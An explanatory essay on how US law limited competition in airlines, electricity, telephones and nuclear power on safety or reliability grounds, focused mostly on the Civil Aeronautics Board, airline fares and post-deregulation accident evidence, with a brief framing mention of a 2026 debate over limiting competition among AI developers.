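# Limiting market competition for safety or reliability: airlines, electricity, telephones, nuclear power and what they suggest for AI

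## What does it mean to suspend competition for safety or reliability?

For much of the twentieth century, US law limited or abolished competition in airlines, electricity, telephones and nuclear power. A large airline needed a federal certificate for each route it flew between states, and the government could refuse one even to a competent applicant. Most households could buy electricity from only one company. A single firm, AT&T, ran nearly all long-distance telephone service and most local lines. From 1946 to 1954 no private company could own a nuclear power plant. Lawmakers defended these arrangements partly by arguing that competition would make the services dangerous or unreliable. Most of the arrangements had ended by the close of the century, but in 2026 politicians and companies in Washington were disputing whether to limit competition among AI developers on similar grounds.

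### Economic regulation and safety regulation

Economic regulation is government control of which firms may enter an industry, what they may charge and which markets they must serve. Safety regulation sets rules for how firms build, run and inspect their equipment, and it applies however many firms the industry has. A country can have either kind without the other, though people often conflate them in public debate.

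American aviation has had safety regulation both with and without economic regulation. U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act* (1926) made safety regulation a federal job and gave the Secretary of Commerce a duty to foster flying. Twelve years later, U.S. Congress' *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) added control over which airlines could enter and leave the business, according to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*. In 1978 Congress abolished most of the economic controls. Passenger safety rules, pilot certification and air traffic control remained, according to Navasarkian's *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*.

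US regulation of medicines also separated safety from price. *Learning from the Past* (Rose, 2014) noted that US regulators decided which drugs were safe and effective enough to sell but did not directly oversee prices outside the government's own health programmes, while most other rich countries controlled both. Conversely, Litan's *Regulation* cites insurance as a market where some price control persisted despite competition among many firms. Nobody's physical safety depended on the price of a policy.

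Safety regulation is harder to distinguish from limits on competition when it involves licensing, because a safety licence also keeps some firms out. Litan counts the licensing of doctors and nuclear plants as entry control. A useful test is whether the government would reject an applicant that meets every technical standard. If it would, because it thinks the market already has enough suppliers, it is regulating competition. Current U.S. aviation law lists economic and safety duties separately, but they overlap. Under U.S. Code's *§ 40101. Policy*, the official in charge of economic matters must place "maximum reliance on competitive market forces", but the first two items on that official's list are safety and weighing the safety implications of any new service before authorizing it.

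Safety and reliability are also different goals. A service is safe if nobody gets hurt and reliable if it does not stop. The two often go together, since a blackout in a cold winter can kill people, but they can also conflict. An airline that grounds a suspect plane gives up reliability for safety, while a power company that keeps a faulty reactor running through a heat wave gives up safety for reliability. So evidence that a protected monopoly supplied power reliably is not evidence that it ran its plants safely. There are trade-offs within reliability too. Grid operators use load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

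### The tools

Entry control means that a firm needs permission to start or to expand into a new market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, issued more certificates in good times and fewer when the economy was slow or fuel was expensive, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Price control can be a ceiling, which protects customers from a monopolist, or a floor, which protects firms from one another. Both are called rate regulation, though they are nearly opposite policies.

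An exclusive franchise is a legal right to be the only supplier in a territory, usually paired with a duty to serve everyone there. An antitrust exemption formally restricts competition less. Several firms stay in business, but the law permits them to make otherwise illegal agreements, such as to merge or coordinate prices. State ownership shuts out private rivals altogether. Rose observes that the United States mostly controlled prices and entry, while state ownership was more common elsewhere, which makes the first years of American nuclear power an exception.

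In *Regulation in Theory and Practice* (1981), Joskow and Noll reviewed some 25 years of economic research and reported near-unanimous agreement that controlling prices and entry in industries with many firms wastes money, usually through higher prices, higher costs and slower technical progress. They limited this conclusion to industries where there is no case for intervening to affect quality directly, and anyone who wants to limit competition for safety is claiming that such a case exists.

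### The reasons

Competition is called destructive when it drives prices so low that firms skimp on safety, fail, or leave customers unserved. The usual argument that competition does this starts with fixed costs. Flying a half-empty plane costs almost as much as flying a full one, so in a slump an airline does better to sell a seat at nearly any price than to leave it empty. Its rivals do the same, and fares fall below the full cost of running an airline. The drafters of the 1938 Act had this in mind. Time's *Civil Aeronautics Authority* quoted their policy clause, which includes both "the highest degree of safety" and a warning against "destructive competitive practices".

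*Transportation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1988) describes how critics of airline and trucking deregulation thought low prices would lead to accidents. They expected thin margins to force firms to cut training and maintenance and to keep old equipment in service. They expected managers to press pilots to fly tired, in bad weather or with faulty equipment. They also expected open entry to bring in new firms with inexperienced managers and cheap, badly maintained planes. Any of these predictions could hold without the others.

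Heavy losses alone do not show that competition is destructive. *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?* found that the losses after deregulation were concentrated in the trunk carriers, the big established long-haul airlines, while the smaller local service carriers as a group made operating profits of $160 million in 1980 and $177 million in 1981. This looks more like some firms losing to others than like competition ruining the whole industry.

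A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Two sets of electric wires down the same street cost about twice as much as one set and deliver the same power. McNish (2025), in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, traces the idea to the late nineteenth century, when economists were trying to explain why railroads, telecommunications and electric power did not behave like other markets. McNish finds that nobody has added a technology to the list since the 1930s. The basic argument for natural monopoly is about cost, not safety. Reliability became part of the case through the duty to serve and the hope that a firm with a secure income would build spare capacity. McNish also argues for applying the test to a particular asset or service rather than a whole company. By that standard, local wires might qualify while the power stations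 feeding them do not.

In some industries, all the participants share one system, so a careless participant can hurt everyone else. A generator that trips off without warning disturbs the whole grid. Telephone companies argued that a badly made device plugged into one customer's line could interfere with other people's calls. The careless firm bears only part of the harm its mistakes cause, so it takes too little care. This is at least as good a reason for technical standards for connecting to the system as it is for a single owner. The case for a single owner needs a further argument, for example that nobody could write good enough standards or enforce them.

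Controlling dangerous knowledge differs from the other reasons for limiting competition because it applies even if every firm is careful. Much of the knowledge needed to build a reactor also helps in making a bomb. Competing firms spread know-how by hiring each other's engineers, selling abroad and copying what works. Each new holder of a secret makes a leak more likely, and a leak can't be undone. Prices have little effect on this risk, so governments used secrecy and state ownership instead.

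### Two airlines and a $5 repair

Of these reasons, destructive competition relates most directly to safety, and a small example shows the conditions under which the argument holds. Suppose two airlines each sell a million tickets a year at $100 a ticket. Careful maintenance costs $5 a ticket, all other costs come to $90 a ticket, and passengers cannot observe whether an airline does the maintenance.

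Suppose a careful airline keeps $5 a ticket and one that skimps on safety keeps $10. If passengers cannot tell them apart, each airline gains $5 a ticket by skimping, whatever its rival does. Both skimp, and passengers bear the extra risk. Eventually the airlines may suffer too. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) showed that buyers who understand this incentive will refuse to pay for quality they do not expect to get. Careful service then disappears from the market, even if every passenger would have paid the extra $5.

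A fare war makes things worse. The careful airline loses money at any fare below $95 and the careless one only below $90, so at $93 only the careless one survives. This is the sound part of the destructive-competition argument, and a legal minimum fare of $100 prevents that outcome. The minimum fare lets airlines afford maintenance but gives them no added reason to do it. At $100, an airline keeps $5 if it is careful and $10 if it is not. At $110, it keeps $15 or $20. Skipping maintenance is worth an extra $5 at any fare.

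Franchise value is the future profit a protected firm would lose if it lost its licence or its reputation. Suppose a year of skimping on safety adds five percentage points to the chance that an airline loses its business, because a regulator revokes its certificate or a crash ruins its reputation. Suppose also that investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year, so a steady $1 a year is worth $10 today. In every case below, skimping saves $5 million a year and sales stay at a million tickets.

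| Situation | Yearly profit if careful | Franchise value | Expected loss from a year of skimping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare of $95, no profit left | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fare of $100 | $5 million | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Floor of $110 | $15 million | $150 million | $7.5 million |
| Floor of $110, with $12 a ticket spent on extra flights and meals | $3 million | $30 million | $1.5 million |

Taking care is more profitable than skimping only when there is a $110 fare floor and no extra spending. In that case, skimping saves $5 million but risks $7.5 million. The higher fare encourages care indirectly, by making the franchise more valuable to the airline. If nobody can take the franchise away, the airline risks nothing by skimping, so it skimps at any fare.

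The $95 case is Klein and Leffler's main result. They assumed that every customer hears at once about a firm that cheats and never buys its high-quality product again, which is about the harshest punishment a market can deliver. Even then, a firm selling at the fully competitive price will cheat, because it has no future profit to lose. Under fairly mild conditions, a price far enough above cost prevents this, because a firm that cheats collects the higher price only once, while an honest firm collects it every year. Their model has no regulator and no limit on entry. Brand names and money sunk in firm-specific assets can take their place, so the theory gives a reason to want firms to be profitable but doesn't show that they need protection from competition.

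The last row of the table describes what airlines tended to do with a guaranteed fare. Joskow and Noll explain that regulators can fix prices more easily than quality, so airlines competed with more frequent flights, newer aircraft and better meals until the extra profit was gone. Moses and Savage describe the same cycle, in which the Board granted a fare increase and airlines soon spent it on another round of service competition. To preserve franchise value, a regulator would have to restrain service competition as well.

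Some of the best evidence that franchise value restrains risk comes from banking. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, followed more than 100 US bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. They measured franchise value by comparing a company's market value with the approximate cost of replacing its assets, and risk by how much its share price fluctuated. Companies with more franchise value were less risky, held more capital and spread their loans more widely. In an earlier study, Michael Keeley argued that growing competition had eroded franchise value and so encouraged the risk-taking behind the bank failures of the 1980s.

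Findings about banks can't safely be applied to airlines. A bank that gambles and loses becomes insolvent, and its owners lose the franchise more or less automatically, whereas an airline can skimp on safety for years without a crash. Demsetz and colleagues also thought that, by the period they studied, protection from competition had become a less important source of franchise value, while efficiency and good relationships with borrowers still mattered. Their result is therefore better evidence about firms with something to lose than about firms the law has shielded from competition.

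Direct safety regulation can also change the airline's choice, without limiting competition. If inspectors caught half of all skimping, a fine of a little over $10 million would make care worthwhile at any fare and with any number of airlines. If they caught one case in twenty, the fine would have to exceed $100 million, twice what the careful airline's business is worth at a $100 fare, and the firm might go bankrupt before paying it. So the case for protecting profits is strongest where inspectors catch little of the skimping. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, points out that insurers and employees also have strong reasons to penalize a careless airline, although an airline that knows more than they do may still spend too little on safety.

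An exclusive franchise makes it harder for a regulator to credibly threaten a company with closure. A regulator can ground one airline and let passengers fly with another, but it cannot easily shut down a city's only power company. The threat is believable only if someone else can take over the business while the old owners lose their stake. Bank regulators do something like this when they find a buyer for a failed bank.

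### Four regimes

The dates below are approximate for electricity and telephones, where control was introduced and removed piecemeal. The stated reasons are the ones supporters gave in public. They may not have been the real ones, since the protected firms often wanted protection too.

| Industry | Dates | Main tools | Stated reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 1938–1978 | Entry and price control, antitrust immunity | Destructive competition, including its effect on safety | Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978; the Board closed at the end of 1984 |
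| Electricity | From about 1907 | Exclusive franchises with state price control | Natural monopoly and reliable service for all | Some states opened generation or retail sales to competition from the 1990s; many kept their monopolies |
| Telephones | About 1921–1984 | Antitrust exemption for mergers, price control, limits on outside equipment | Natural monopoly and protection of a shared network | An antitrust settlement broke up AT&T in 1984; Congress opened local service in 1996 |
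| Nuclear power | 1946–1954 | State ownership and secrecy | Control of dangerous knowledge | Congress allowed licensed private reactors in 1954 and private ownership of their fuel in 1964 |

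## How did the Civil Aeronautics Board limit airline competition, and what did passengers pay?

Congress set up the system of airline regulation in June 1938 with the Civil Aeronautics Act. Its policy clause listed aims for the regulators to balance. The clause mentioned safety twice, but called for competition only "to the extent necessary to assure the sound development" of an air system fit for commerce, the mail and national defence. The regulators could therefore decide that a route had enough competition, or too much. They also had a duty to promote flying, so they were supposed to want the airlines they policed to thrive.

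The Act dealt with safety and economics under separate titles, and an airline needed a certificate under each. For the safety certificate, it had to show that it had adequate equipment and could operate safely. For the economic one, it had to show that the public needed the service. The fines differed too. Breaking a safety rule carried a civil penalty of up to $1,000, while an airline that knowingly gave a customer a secret discount committed a crime and faced a fine of up to $5,000. (Regulators could also ground an unsafe plane or revoke a safety certificate, so the fines alone understate their safety powers.)

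The Civil Aeronautics Board, called the Civil Aeronautics Authority until 1940, controlled routes and fares throughout the next thirty years, while responsibility for safety moved from one agency to another.

| From | Wrote the safety rules | Investigated crashes | Controlled routes and fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Civil Aeronautics Authority | Air Safety Board | Civil Aeronautics Authority |
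| 1940 | Civil Aeronautics Board | Civil Aeronautics Board | Civil Aeronautics Board |
| 1958 | Federal Aviation Agency | Civil Aeronautics Board | Civil Aeronautics Board |
| 1967 | Federal Aviation Administration | National Transportation Safety Board | Civil Aeronautics Board |

The original Air Safety Board had three members, one of them a working airline pilot, and worked independently of the Authority. President Roosevelt ended that arrangement in 1940. For the next 18 years, the Board decided how many airlines could fly, wrote their safety rules and investigated their crashes, while a separate Civil Aeronautics Administration certified pilots and planes and ran air traffic control. The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* (U.S. Congress, 1958) gave the Board and the head of the new aviation agency separate statements of policy. Finally, a 1966 law created the Department of Transportation.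 As a result, the Board lost accident investigation and had little left to do but regulate the airlines' business, according to Harris's *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)*. Congress therefore did not have to dismantle a safety agency when it later abolished the Board.

### Getting a route

An airline that wanted to fly between two cities applied for a certificate naming the end points and any stops between them. The Board published the application, and anyone with an interest, including airlines already on the route, could file a protest. After a public hearing, the Board decided whether the applicant was "fit, willing, and able" and whether "the public convenience and necessity" required the service. By law, it had to refuse the application if either condition was not met.

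Airlines already in business had a much easier time. An airline that had flown a route continuously from May 14, 1938 until the new rules took effect only had to prove this to claim the route, unless its service had been inadequate. Sixteen airlines, the original trunk carriers, got their networks this way. The Board never admitted another trunk carrier, and by the mid-1970s it had refused nearly one hundred petitions from would-be newcomers, although passenger traffic had grown by about 14 percent a year. By then, mergers had reduced the 16 trunk carriers to 11.

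Sometimes the Board let an application expire without a hearing. Levine, in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, a 1976 lecture, gave the example of World Airways, a charter company that applied in 1966 to fly between Long Beach and New York for $79. The Board placed the case low on its list of hearings, and the application lapsed under a Board rule because it wasn't heard within three years. World applied again, offering $89 when the regular fare was $174. Levine, who had been a lawyer at the Board around the time of the first application, calculated with an airline economist that World would have earned 30 to 40 percent on its investment with its planes two-thirds to three-quarters full. Levine was campaigning for deregulation by then, and nobody could test the estimate because World wasn't flying the route.

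Established airlines also had trouble expanding. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) reports that a trunk carrier had to show that entering a route would not harm the airline already there. According to Navasarkian, Continental Airlines spent eight years seeking permission to fly from Denver to San Diego and ended up suing the Board. In 1958, 23 of the 100 busiest city pairs each had a single airline carrying at least 90 percent of passengers, and another 57 each had two airlines that together carried that share.

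The Board did license some smaller operators, but on terms that limited their competition with the trunk carriers. Eads recounts that in 1944 it began what it called an "experiment" in service to small, isolated cities, despite poor prospects for traffic. The resulting local service airlines mostly fed passengers to the trunks, and as late as 1978 they accounted for less than a tenth of domestic passenger travel. Pilots returning from the Second World War started many of the other small operators, known as irregular carriers. The Board let these carriers fly only if they avoided "any reasonable semblance of regularity as to schedule or route", as Prettyman (1956) put it in *Am. Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd*, a court opinion on the Board's later order dropping the requirement. It is hard to see how this requirement served either safety or reliability.

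### Fares, mail and mergers

Airlines had to file every fare with the Board, publish it and give thirty days' notice of any change. A 1934 law had focused on keeping prices from going too high. The 1938 Act also let the Board set minimum fares, and the focus shifted to making sure that airlines earned enough. The Board generally approved across-the-board increases and was suspicious of discounts. An airline with older, slower planes could not charge less than a rival with new ones, so it had a strong reason to buy new planes too.

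The Board had other ways to prop up a weak airline. Congress told it to consider each carrier's "need" when it set payments for carrying mail, so an airline in trouble could get more for the same work. The Board also awarded profitable new routes to struggling airlines and unprofitable ones to airlines that were doing well. It adopted a formal standard for fares only after an investigation that ran from 1970 to 1974. The standard was based on average industry costs, a 12 percent return and planes 55 percent full.

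Airlines needed the Board's approval to merge. The law required the Board to approve a merger unless it found the deal contrary to the public interest or likely to create a monopoly that restrained competition or endangered another airline. Airlines also had to file with the Board any agreements they made with each other, including agreements to eliminate "destructive, oppressive, or wasteful competition". Mergers and agreements that the Board approved were exempt from the antitrust laws. The airlines became fairly cooperative. Under the Mutual Aid Pact of 1958, they compensated any member whose workers went on strike, and some researchers have argued that the payments made a few airlines more profitable during a strike than when operating normally.

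### The part the Board could not control

The 1938 Act barred the Board from using certificates to restrict an airline's right to add flights, change aircraft or improve the cabin. The Board could require a minimum level of service and stop an airline from abandoning a route, but it could not order an airline to fly less often. Some popular accounts wrongly describe it as setting flight schedules.

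When every airline charges the same fare, passengers pick the most convenient departure, and the airline with the most flights tends to get a larger share of passengers than its share of flights. Each airline therefore adds flights. Most of the passengers on a new flight come from rivals, who respond by adding flights too.

Suppose a 100-seat plane costs $5,000 to fly, however many people are aboard. At a fare of $100, the airline breaks even with 50 passengers, so airlines add flights until the average plane is about half full. If the Board raises the fare to $125 to restore their profits, they break even with 40 passengers, and they add flights until the average plane carries about that many. In this simple case, the fare determines how empty the planes are and has no lasting effect on profit.

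From 1960 to 1965, airlines flying only within California filled more than 71 percent of their seats, at least 15 percentage points more than the trunk carriers, the large interstate airlines that the Board regulated. By the early 1970s the industry average had fallen below 50 percent. Levine thought even this figure understated the waste, because airlines typically put about 250 seats in a DC-10 that could hold about 350, so a half-full plane carried only about 36 percent of the people it could. Levine also blamed regulation for the DC-7, which cost 10 to 20 percent more to operate than the model before it and whose one advantage was that it could cross the country nonstop.

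Some of the money went to employees. Estimates based on how pay changed after deregulation put their gain from regulation at about 10 to 15 percent of wages, although some researchers think this method misses part of the gain. Passengers also benefited from frequent flights and from having empty seats next to them. But planes seem to have been emptier than reasonable estimates of the value of passengers' time could justify, except on fairly short monopoly routes.

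Borenstein and Rose report that high fares did not bring the airlines unusually high profits, so protection from competition probably added little to the franchise value that might have made them more careful.

### Cheaper flights inside California and Texas

The Board generally regulated only flights that crossed a state line. California and Texas regulated airlines that flew only within their borders, which gave economists something close to a natural experiment. The 1965 fares below come from an article by Levine, quoted by Borenstein and Rose, and the 1976 fares come from Levine's lecture.

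| Year | Fare outside the Board's control | Comparable fare under the Board |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Los Angeles–San Francisco: $11.43 by turboprop, $13.50 by jet | Boston–Washington, 59 miles farther: $24.65 |
| 1976 | Los Angeles–San Francisco: $22.50 | Same route on an interstate ticket: $44; Boston–Washington: $51 |
| 1976 | Dallas–San Antonio: $25, or $15 at night and on weekends | Same route: $37 |

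William Jordan's 1970 book *Airline Regulation in America* compared California routes with those of the Northeast more systematically. It found that without the Board, interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower, according to Reason's *Trends* (1973). Passengers were therefore paying 47 to 89 percent more than they needed to. Jordan similarly wrote in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (1975) that regulation had let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100 percent extra.

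Jordan's evidence covered only a few routes. Keeler (1972), in *Airline Regulation and Market Performance*, tried to extend it to 30 major routes, using a model of airline costs to estimate the fares a competitive airline would charge. Keeler took the trunk carriers' actual costs, adjusted them as if the carriers had operated more like Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA), the main California carrier, and added a normal return on capital. Actual fares in 1968 were 20 to 95 percent above these estimates. According to Reason, the range in 1972 was 48 to 84 percent.

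A Senate subcommittee then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to check this work. In *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977), GAO reproduced Keeler's results, replaced some of the statistics and extended the estimate to the whole country for 1969 to 1974. It estimated that fares were 22 to 52 percent higher than they would have been with less regulation, so less regulation would have lowered them by about 18 to 34 percent and saved passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The savings would have come from fitting more seats into each plane, filling more of those seats, flying each plane for more hours and using more efficient models. GAO warned that some flights would be more crowded and some routes might have fewer flights.

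The comparison between California and the Northeast is imperfect. California has milder weather, and Los Angeles to San Francisco was the busiest air route in the world in the mid-1960s, which made it easier to run full planes cheaply. Levine argued that low fares had created much of that traffic, which is plausible but can't explain all of it. The two fares for the same trip are better evidence, because the weather and distance were identical and the interstate ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco still cost almost twice as much. But these were short, busy routes, so they show very little about what competition would do for a town with two flights a day.

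The evidence has two other weaknesses. Keeler's model predicted California fares to within about 3 percent, but this was not a fully independent test because the model already drew on PSA's operating experience. California also had its own regulator, though until mid-1965 the state could not control entry and exercised little control over fares, so the 1965 comparison is cleaner than the 1976 one. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of half the fare on the busiest routes. For the country as a whole, GAO's lower range is the safer estimate.

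### How the regime ended

The Board began loosening its own rules before Congress acted. In 1975, while Senator Edward Kennedy was holding hearings on the cost of regulation, the Board's new chairman, John Robson, proposed letting airlines start or stop service on selected routes without permission. The Board approved more discount fares and charter flights in 1976. The economist Alfred Kahn became chairman in 1977 and loosened the rules further. That year American Airlines introduced "Super Saver" fares for people who booked at least two weeks ahead and usually stayed a week or more.

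Peterson, who spent 41 years at Boeing, writes in *Impacts of Airline Deregulation* (2018) that most airlines, airports and aircraft makers opposed deregulation. Levine had told the 1976 audience that fundamental reform was very unlikely because so many organised interests liked things as they were. President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on October 24, 1978, and it phased out the Board's power over routes and fares by January 1983. Borenstein and Rose consider the usual explanations for the timing, including inflation, the oil shock, the academic research and Kennedy's politics, but do not find that they fully explain it.

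### What passengers gained

Adjusted for inflation, the average price of flying a mile fell by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after 1978, about the same as the 2.1 percent a year in the decade before. Traffic also grew faster in the earlier decade. Supporters of deregulation often cite the later drop in fares, but measuring the effect of deregulation requires estimating what fares would have been if the Board had survived.

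The best available benchmark for what passengers would have paid under continued regulation is the Board's own fare formula, which the Department of Transportation kept updating for changes in costs and productivity. In 2011, actual fares were about 26 percent below the formula, a gain to passengers of roughly $31 billion that year. Borenstein and Rose, who made this calculation, also show that it depends heavily on its assumptions. The formula assumes planes are 55 percent full, but in 2011 they were 83 percent full. Spreading the costs over the additional passengers lowers the formula fare by 27 percent, which eliminates the gain. Separately, airlines were selling coach seats for about 15 percent less than the formula in 1977, and carrying that discount forward would remove about half of the gain.

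I would not treat these corrections as equally convincing.

The adjustment for full planes assumes that regulated airlines would have filled 83 percent of their seats, even though competing on frequency had left their planes half empty. On the other hand, the $31 billion ignores most passengers' preference for a half-empty plane over a packed one. The formula also assumes productivity gains under regulation that competition may have caused, so the true benefit could be larger. Passengers as a group very probably benefited, but the size of the gain is uncertain by many billions of dollars a year.

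Not all passengers benefited. Fares fell more on long routes than on short ones and stayed higher at airports where one airline dominated. In 2011, almost a third of economy passengers paid more than the formula fare for their route.

### The case against deregulation

Many airlines failed. By 1984, 47 new carriers had joined the industry, but only seven of them were still flying in 1990. Between 1984 and 1987, 48 carriers, new and old, left through merger or liquidation. Peterson counts billions in shareholder losses, layoffs and the collapse of Pan Am among the harms. Failures have continued, and Spirit Airlines, a large low-fare carrier, filed for bankruptcy in November 2024 and again in August 2025.

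World Airways eventually got to fly across the country, but it was among the airlines that failed. The American Prospect (1992) reported that its costs between Newark and Los Angeles were as much as 20 percent below those of American and United. But the big airlines had built hubs, airports where they gathered passengers from many cities and sent them on to many others, and they could cut fares on just the routes where a newcomer appeared. A committee of the Transportation Research Board (TRB), which advises the government, found that the old airlines also had considerable control over the use of the airports they served, and that the government had allowed several mergers between direct rivals.

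Robert Crandall, who ran American Airlines, had predicted before deregulation that a few very large airlines would dominate the industry. Forty years later, Peterson thought he was right and called the industry an oligopoly, though one with much lower fares than before.

Airline bankruptcies and market concentration call for different remedies. A minimum fare might help airlines that are failing because fares are too low. But it would make matters worse if a few surviving airlines can keep newcomers out. In that case, passengers need stricter merger control or more airport gates open to new airlines. The Transportation Research Board's committees tended to favor opening up airports and advised against new federal rules on unfair pricing, because officials would have trouble telling an unfair fare from a merely low one.

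Small towns have a stronger complaint. Under the Board, airlines were supposed to use profits from busy routes to support quiet ones. Peterson reports that after deregulation many small airports had poor service or none, often at higher fares than between large cities. Levine doubted that the support for quiet routes was ever large. American Airlines said it lost money on its routes between Boston, New York and Washington, yet it ran many flights a day there and never asked to drop them. Levine argued that if a town such as Sidney, Montana deserved air service, the government could pay an airline directly to fly two round trips a day, probably for less than it cost to restrict the whole market. Congress created a similar subsidy, Essential Air Service, in 1978. It was supposed to expire in the 1980s, but small towns had support in Congress, and it was still running when Borenstein and Rose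 wrote in 2014.

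## Were airlines safer when competition was limited?

The high fares of the Board's era might have been worth paying if they had made flying safer. Experts who testified against the 1978 deregulation bill predicted that thinner profits and inexperienced new airlines would lead to more accidents. According to Moses and Savage, they expected safety to suffer most in small towns, where jets would be replaced by new companies flying small planes, often far from any federal inspector.

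After airlines were deregulated, critics said that competition was making them less safe. Thayer wrote in 1986 that competition in any deregulated industry "forces many if not all companies to cheat and cut corners" (quoted in Rose's 1987 *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*). In 1990 the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey was still blaming price competition for harming safety, according to McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*.

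Contrary to the prediction, the established airlines' fatal accident rate fell after deregulation, from 0.46 per million departures in 1970–78 to 0.22 in 1979–85, according to *Airline Safety After Deregulation* (Oster, 2012). It is harder to tell whether flying would have become even safer if the Board had survived.

### Accident rates before and after 1978

Rose's 1987 paper used accident figures for large scheduled US airlines from 1955 to 1986. Accidents per departure fell by about 6.4 percent a year. Rates after deregulation in 1978 were slightly below that trend, whereas they should have been above it if deregulation had made flying more dangerous. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Rose also projected forward the trend from the regulated years alone, and the actual rates after 1978 tended to be lower than the projection.

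In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) extended the data to 1990 and again found no significant change. Accident rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but four years were too few to show whether the underlying risk had risen. Accidents per million flights were 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

Data over a longer period give the critics better evidence. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) fits trends to accident and death rates from 1960 to 1978 and extends them to 1996. Accidents per departure levelled off around 1980 and ended up well above the trend. Deaths per passenger-mile stayed close to their trend until a run of severe crashes in 1994–96. That rate kept falling partly because trips became longer, and most of the danger is in takeoff and landing.

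Savage attributed the levelling-off to technology. The 1960s had brought jets and much better air traffic control, and nothing comparable followed. In 1996 the Boeing 727 and the DC-9 were still the main jets in the domestic fleet. Savage thought airlines would probably have kept them even if continued regulation by the Board had given them the money for replacements, because the jets were good enough and fuel was cheap enough. His explanation seems the more likely one, but nobody can observe what airlines would have done in the 1990s under regulation.

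The answer also depends on which events one counts. A 1993 regression limited to accidents and incidents whose causes were under the airlines' control showed a small but statistically significant adverse effect of deregulation. (An incident is a hazardous event, such as a near-collision, that causes no death, serious injury or major damage.) Leaving out other causes, such as weather, makes sense because competition doesn't affect them. But deciding which causes an airline controls requires judgment, and incident counts are unreliable. Rose notes that new air traffic control software seems to have increased the number of reported near-collisions in the mid-1980s, whether or not more occurred.

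Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn also sorted events by cause, but they used only accidents and found a more favourable result. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent at the established airlines, compared with 54 percent for all accidents. Accidents that began with pilot error fell by at least as much as the total. Oster and Zorn tested whether these accidents became rarer, while the 1993 regression included a time trend and so applied a stricter test, whether they became rarer as fast as before.

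### Profits and accidents

In a 1990 study, Rose tested the mechanism behind the critics' prediction. She compared the accident rates of 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Because the margin came from the year before, the cost of a crash could not explain a low margin. Rose also adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and changes that affected all airlines in a given year.

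Airlines with lower profits had more accidents afterwards. Airlines with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents, for example 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years. The pattern is therefore unlikely to exist merely because some managers are good at both profit and safety.

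The link was strongest among the 15 smallest airlines in the sample, where a five-point fall in margin went with roughly 11 to 15 percent more accidents. Among the six largest, including American, Delta and United, Rose found no clear effect. The accident data were too sparse to prove that small and large airlines differed, but incident reports from 1981 to 1986 showed a clear difference. Rose suggests that inspectors may have watched the biggest airlines more closely, or that those airlines may have found it easier to borrow money in a bad year.

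This result is compatible with an unbroken downward trend in accidents. If deregulation had cut every airline's margin by five percentage points, accidents would have risen by about 5 percent, by Rose's average estimate. Accidents were falling by 6.4 percent a year for other reasons, so the increase would have offset about nine months of that decline. It would also have been very hard to detect, because the industry had only about 15 to 25 accidents a year, and chance alone moves a count that small by a fifth or more.

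Moses and Savage point out that some airlines lost money even when regulation limited competition. About three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation. Savage suggests that the link between profits and safety may partly reflect the 1960s and 1970s, when richer airlines could buy safer jets sooner. Rose suggested using the finding to decide which airlines the government should inspect most closely, and did not treat it as an argument for or against deregulation.

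There is some direct evidence of corner-cutting. In a 1986 survey by the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, 10 percent of pilots said their airlines frequently pressured them to fly with equipment faults that should have grounded the plane, and another 40 percent said this happened sometimes. Savage warns that the union was not impartial. But pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say deregulation had harmed safety, and the union's general politics would not easily explain that difference.

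Maintenance records are more reassuring. Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, examined the histories of Pratt & Whitney jet engines. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines longer between major overhauls, as critics had feared, but the engines did not shut down in flight more often. Kennet concluded that airlines had probably found better overhaul schedules. An earlier version of the study covered only 42 engines at seven airlines, so it could easily have missed bad practice elsewhere.

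### What a crash costs an airline

Even a struggling airline has a reason to be careful if a crash would cost it a lot. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman measured that cost in 1988, using 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. Rose reports that in the 62 accidents with passengers aboard, the airline's shares lost an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day after the accident, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

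That is a weak deterrent by itself. If a year of skimping raised the chance of a fatal crash by ten percentage points, an enormous increase, the expected loss to shareholders would be $1.2 million, less than the $5 million a year that skimping saved in the earlier example of the $5 repair.

Passengers seem to have reacted more strongly to crashes after deregulation. From 1960 to 1977, a crash had almost no effect on an airline's traffic. In 13 accidents from 1978 to 1985, the airline lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. The estimate is barely statistically significant, and there is little evidence that passengers switched to competitors.

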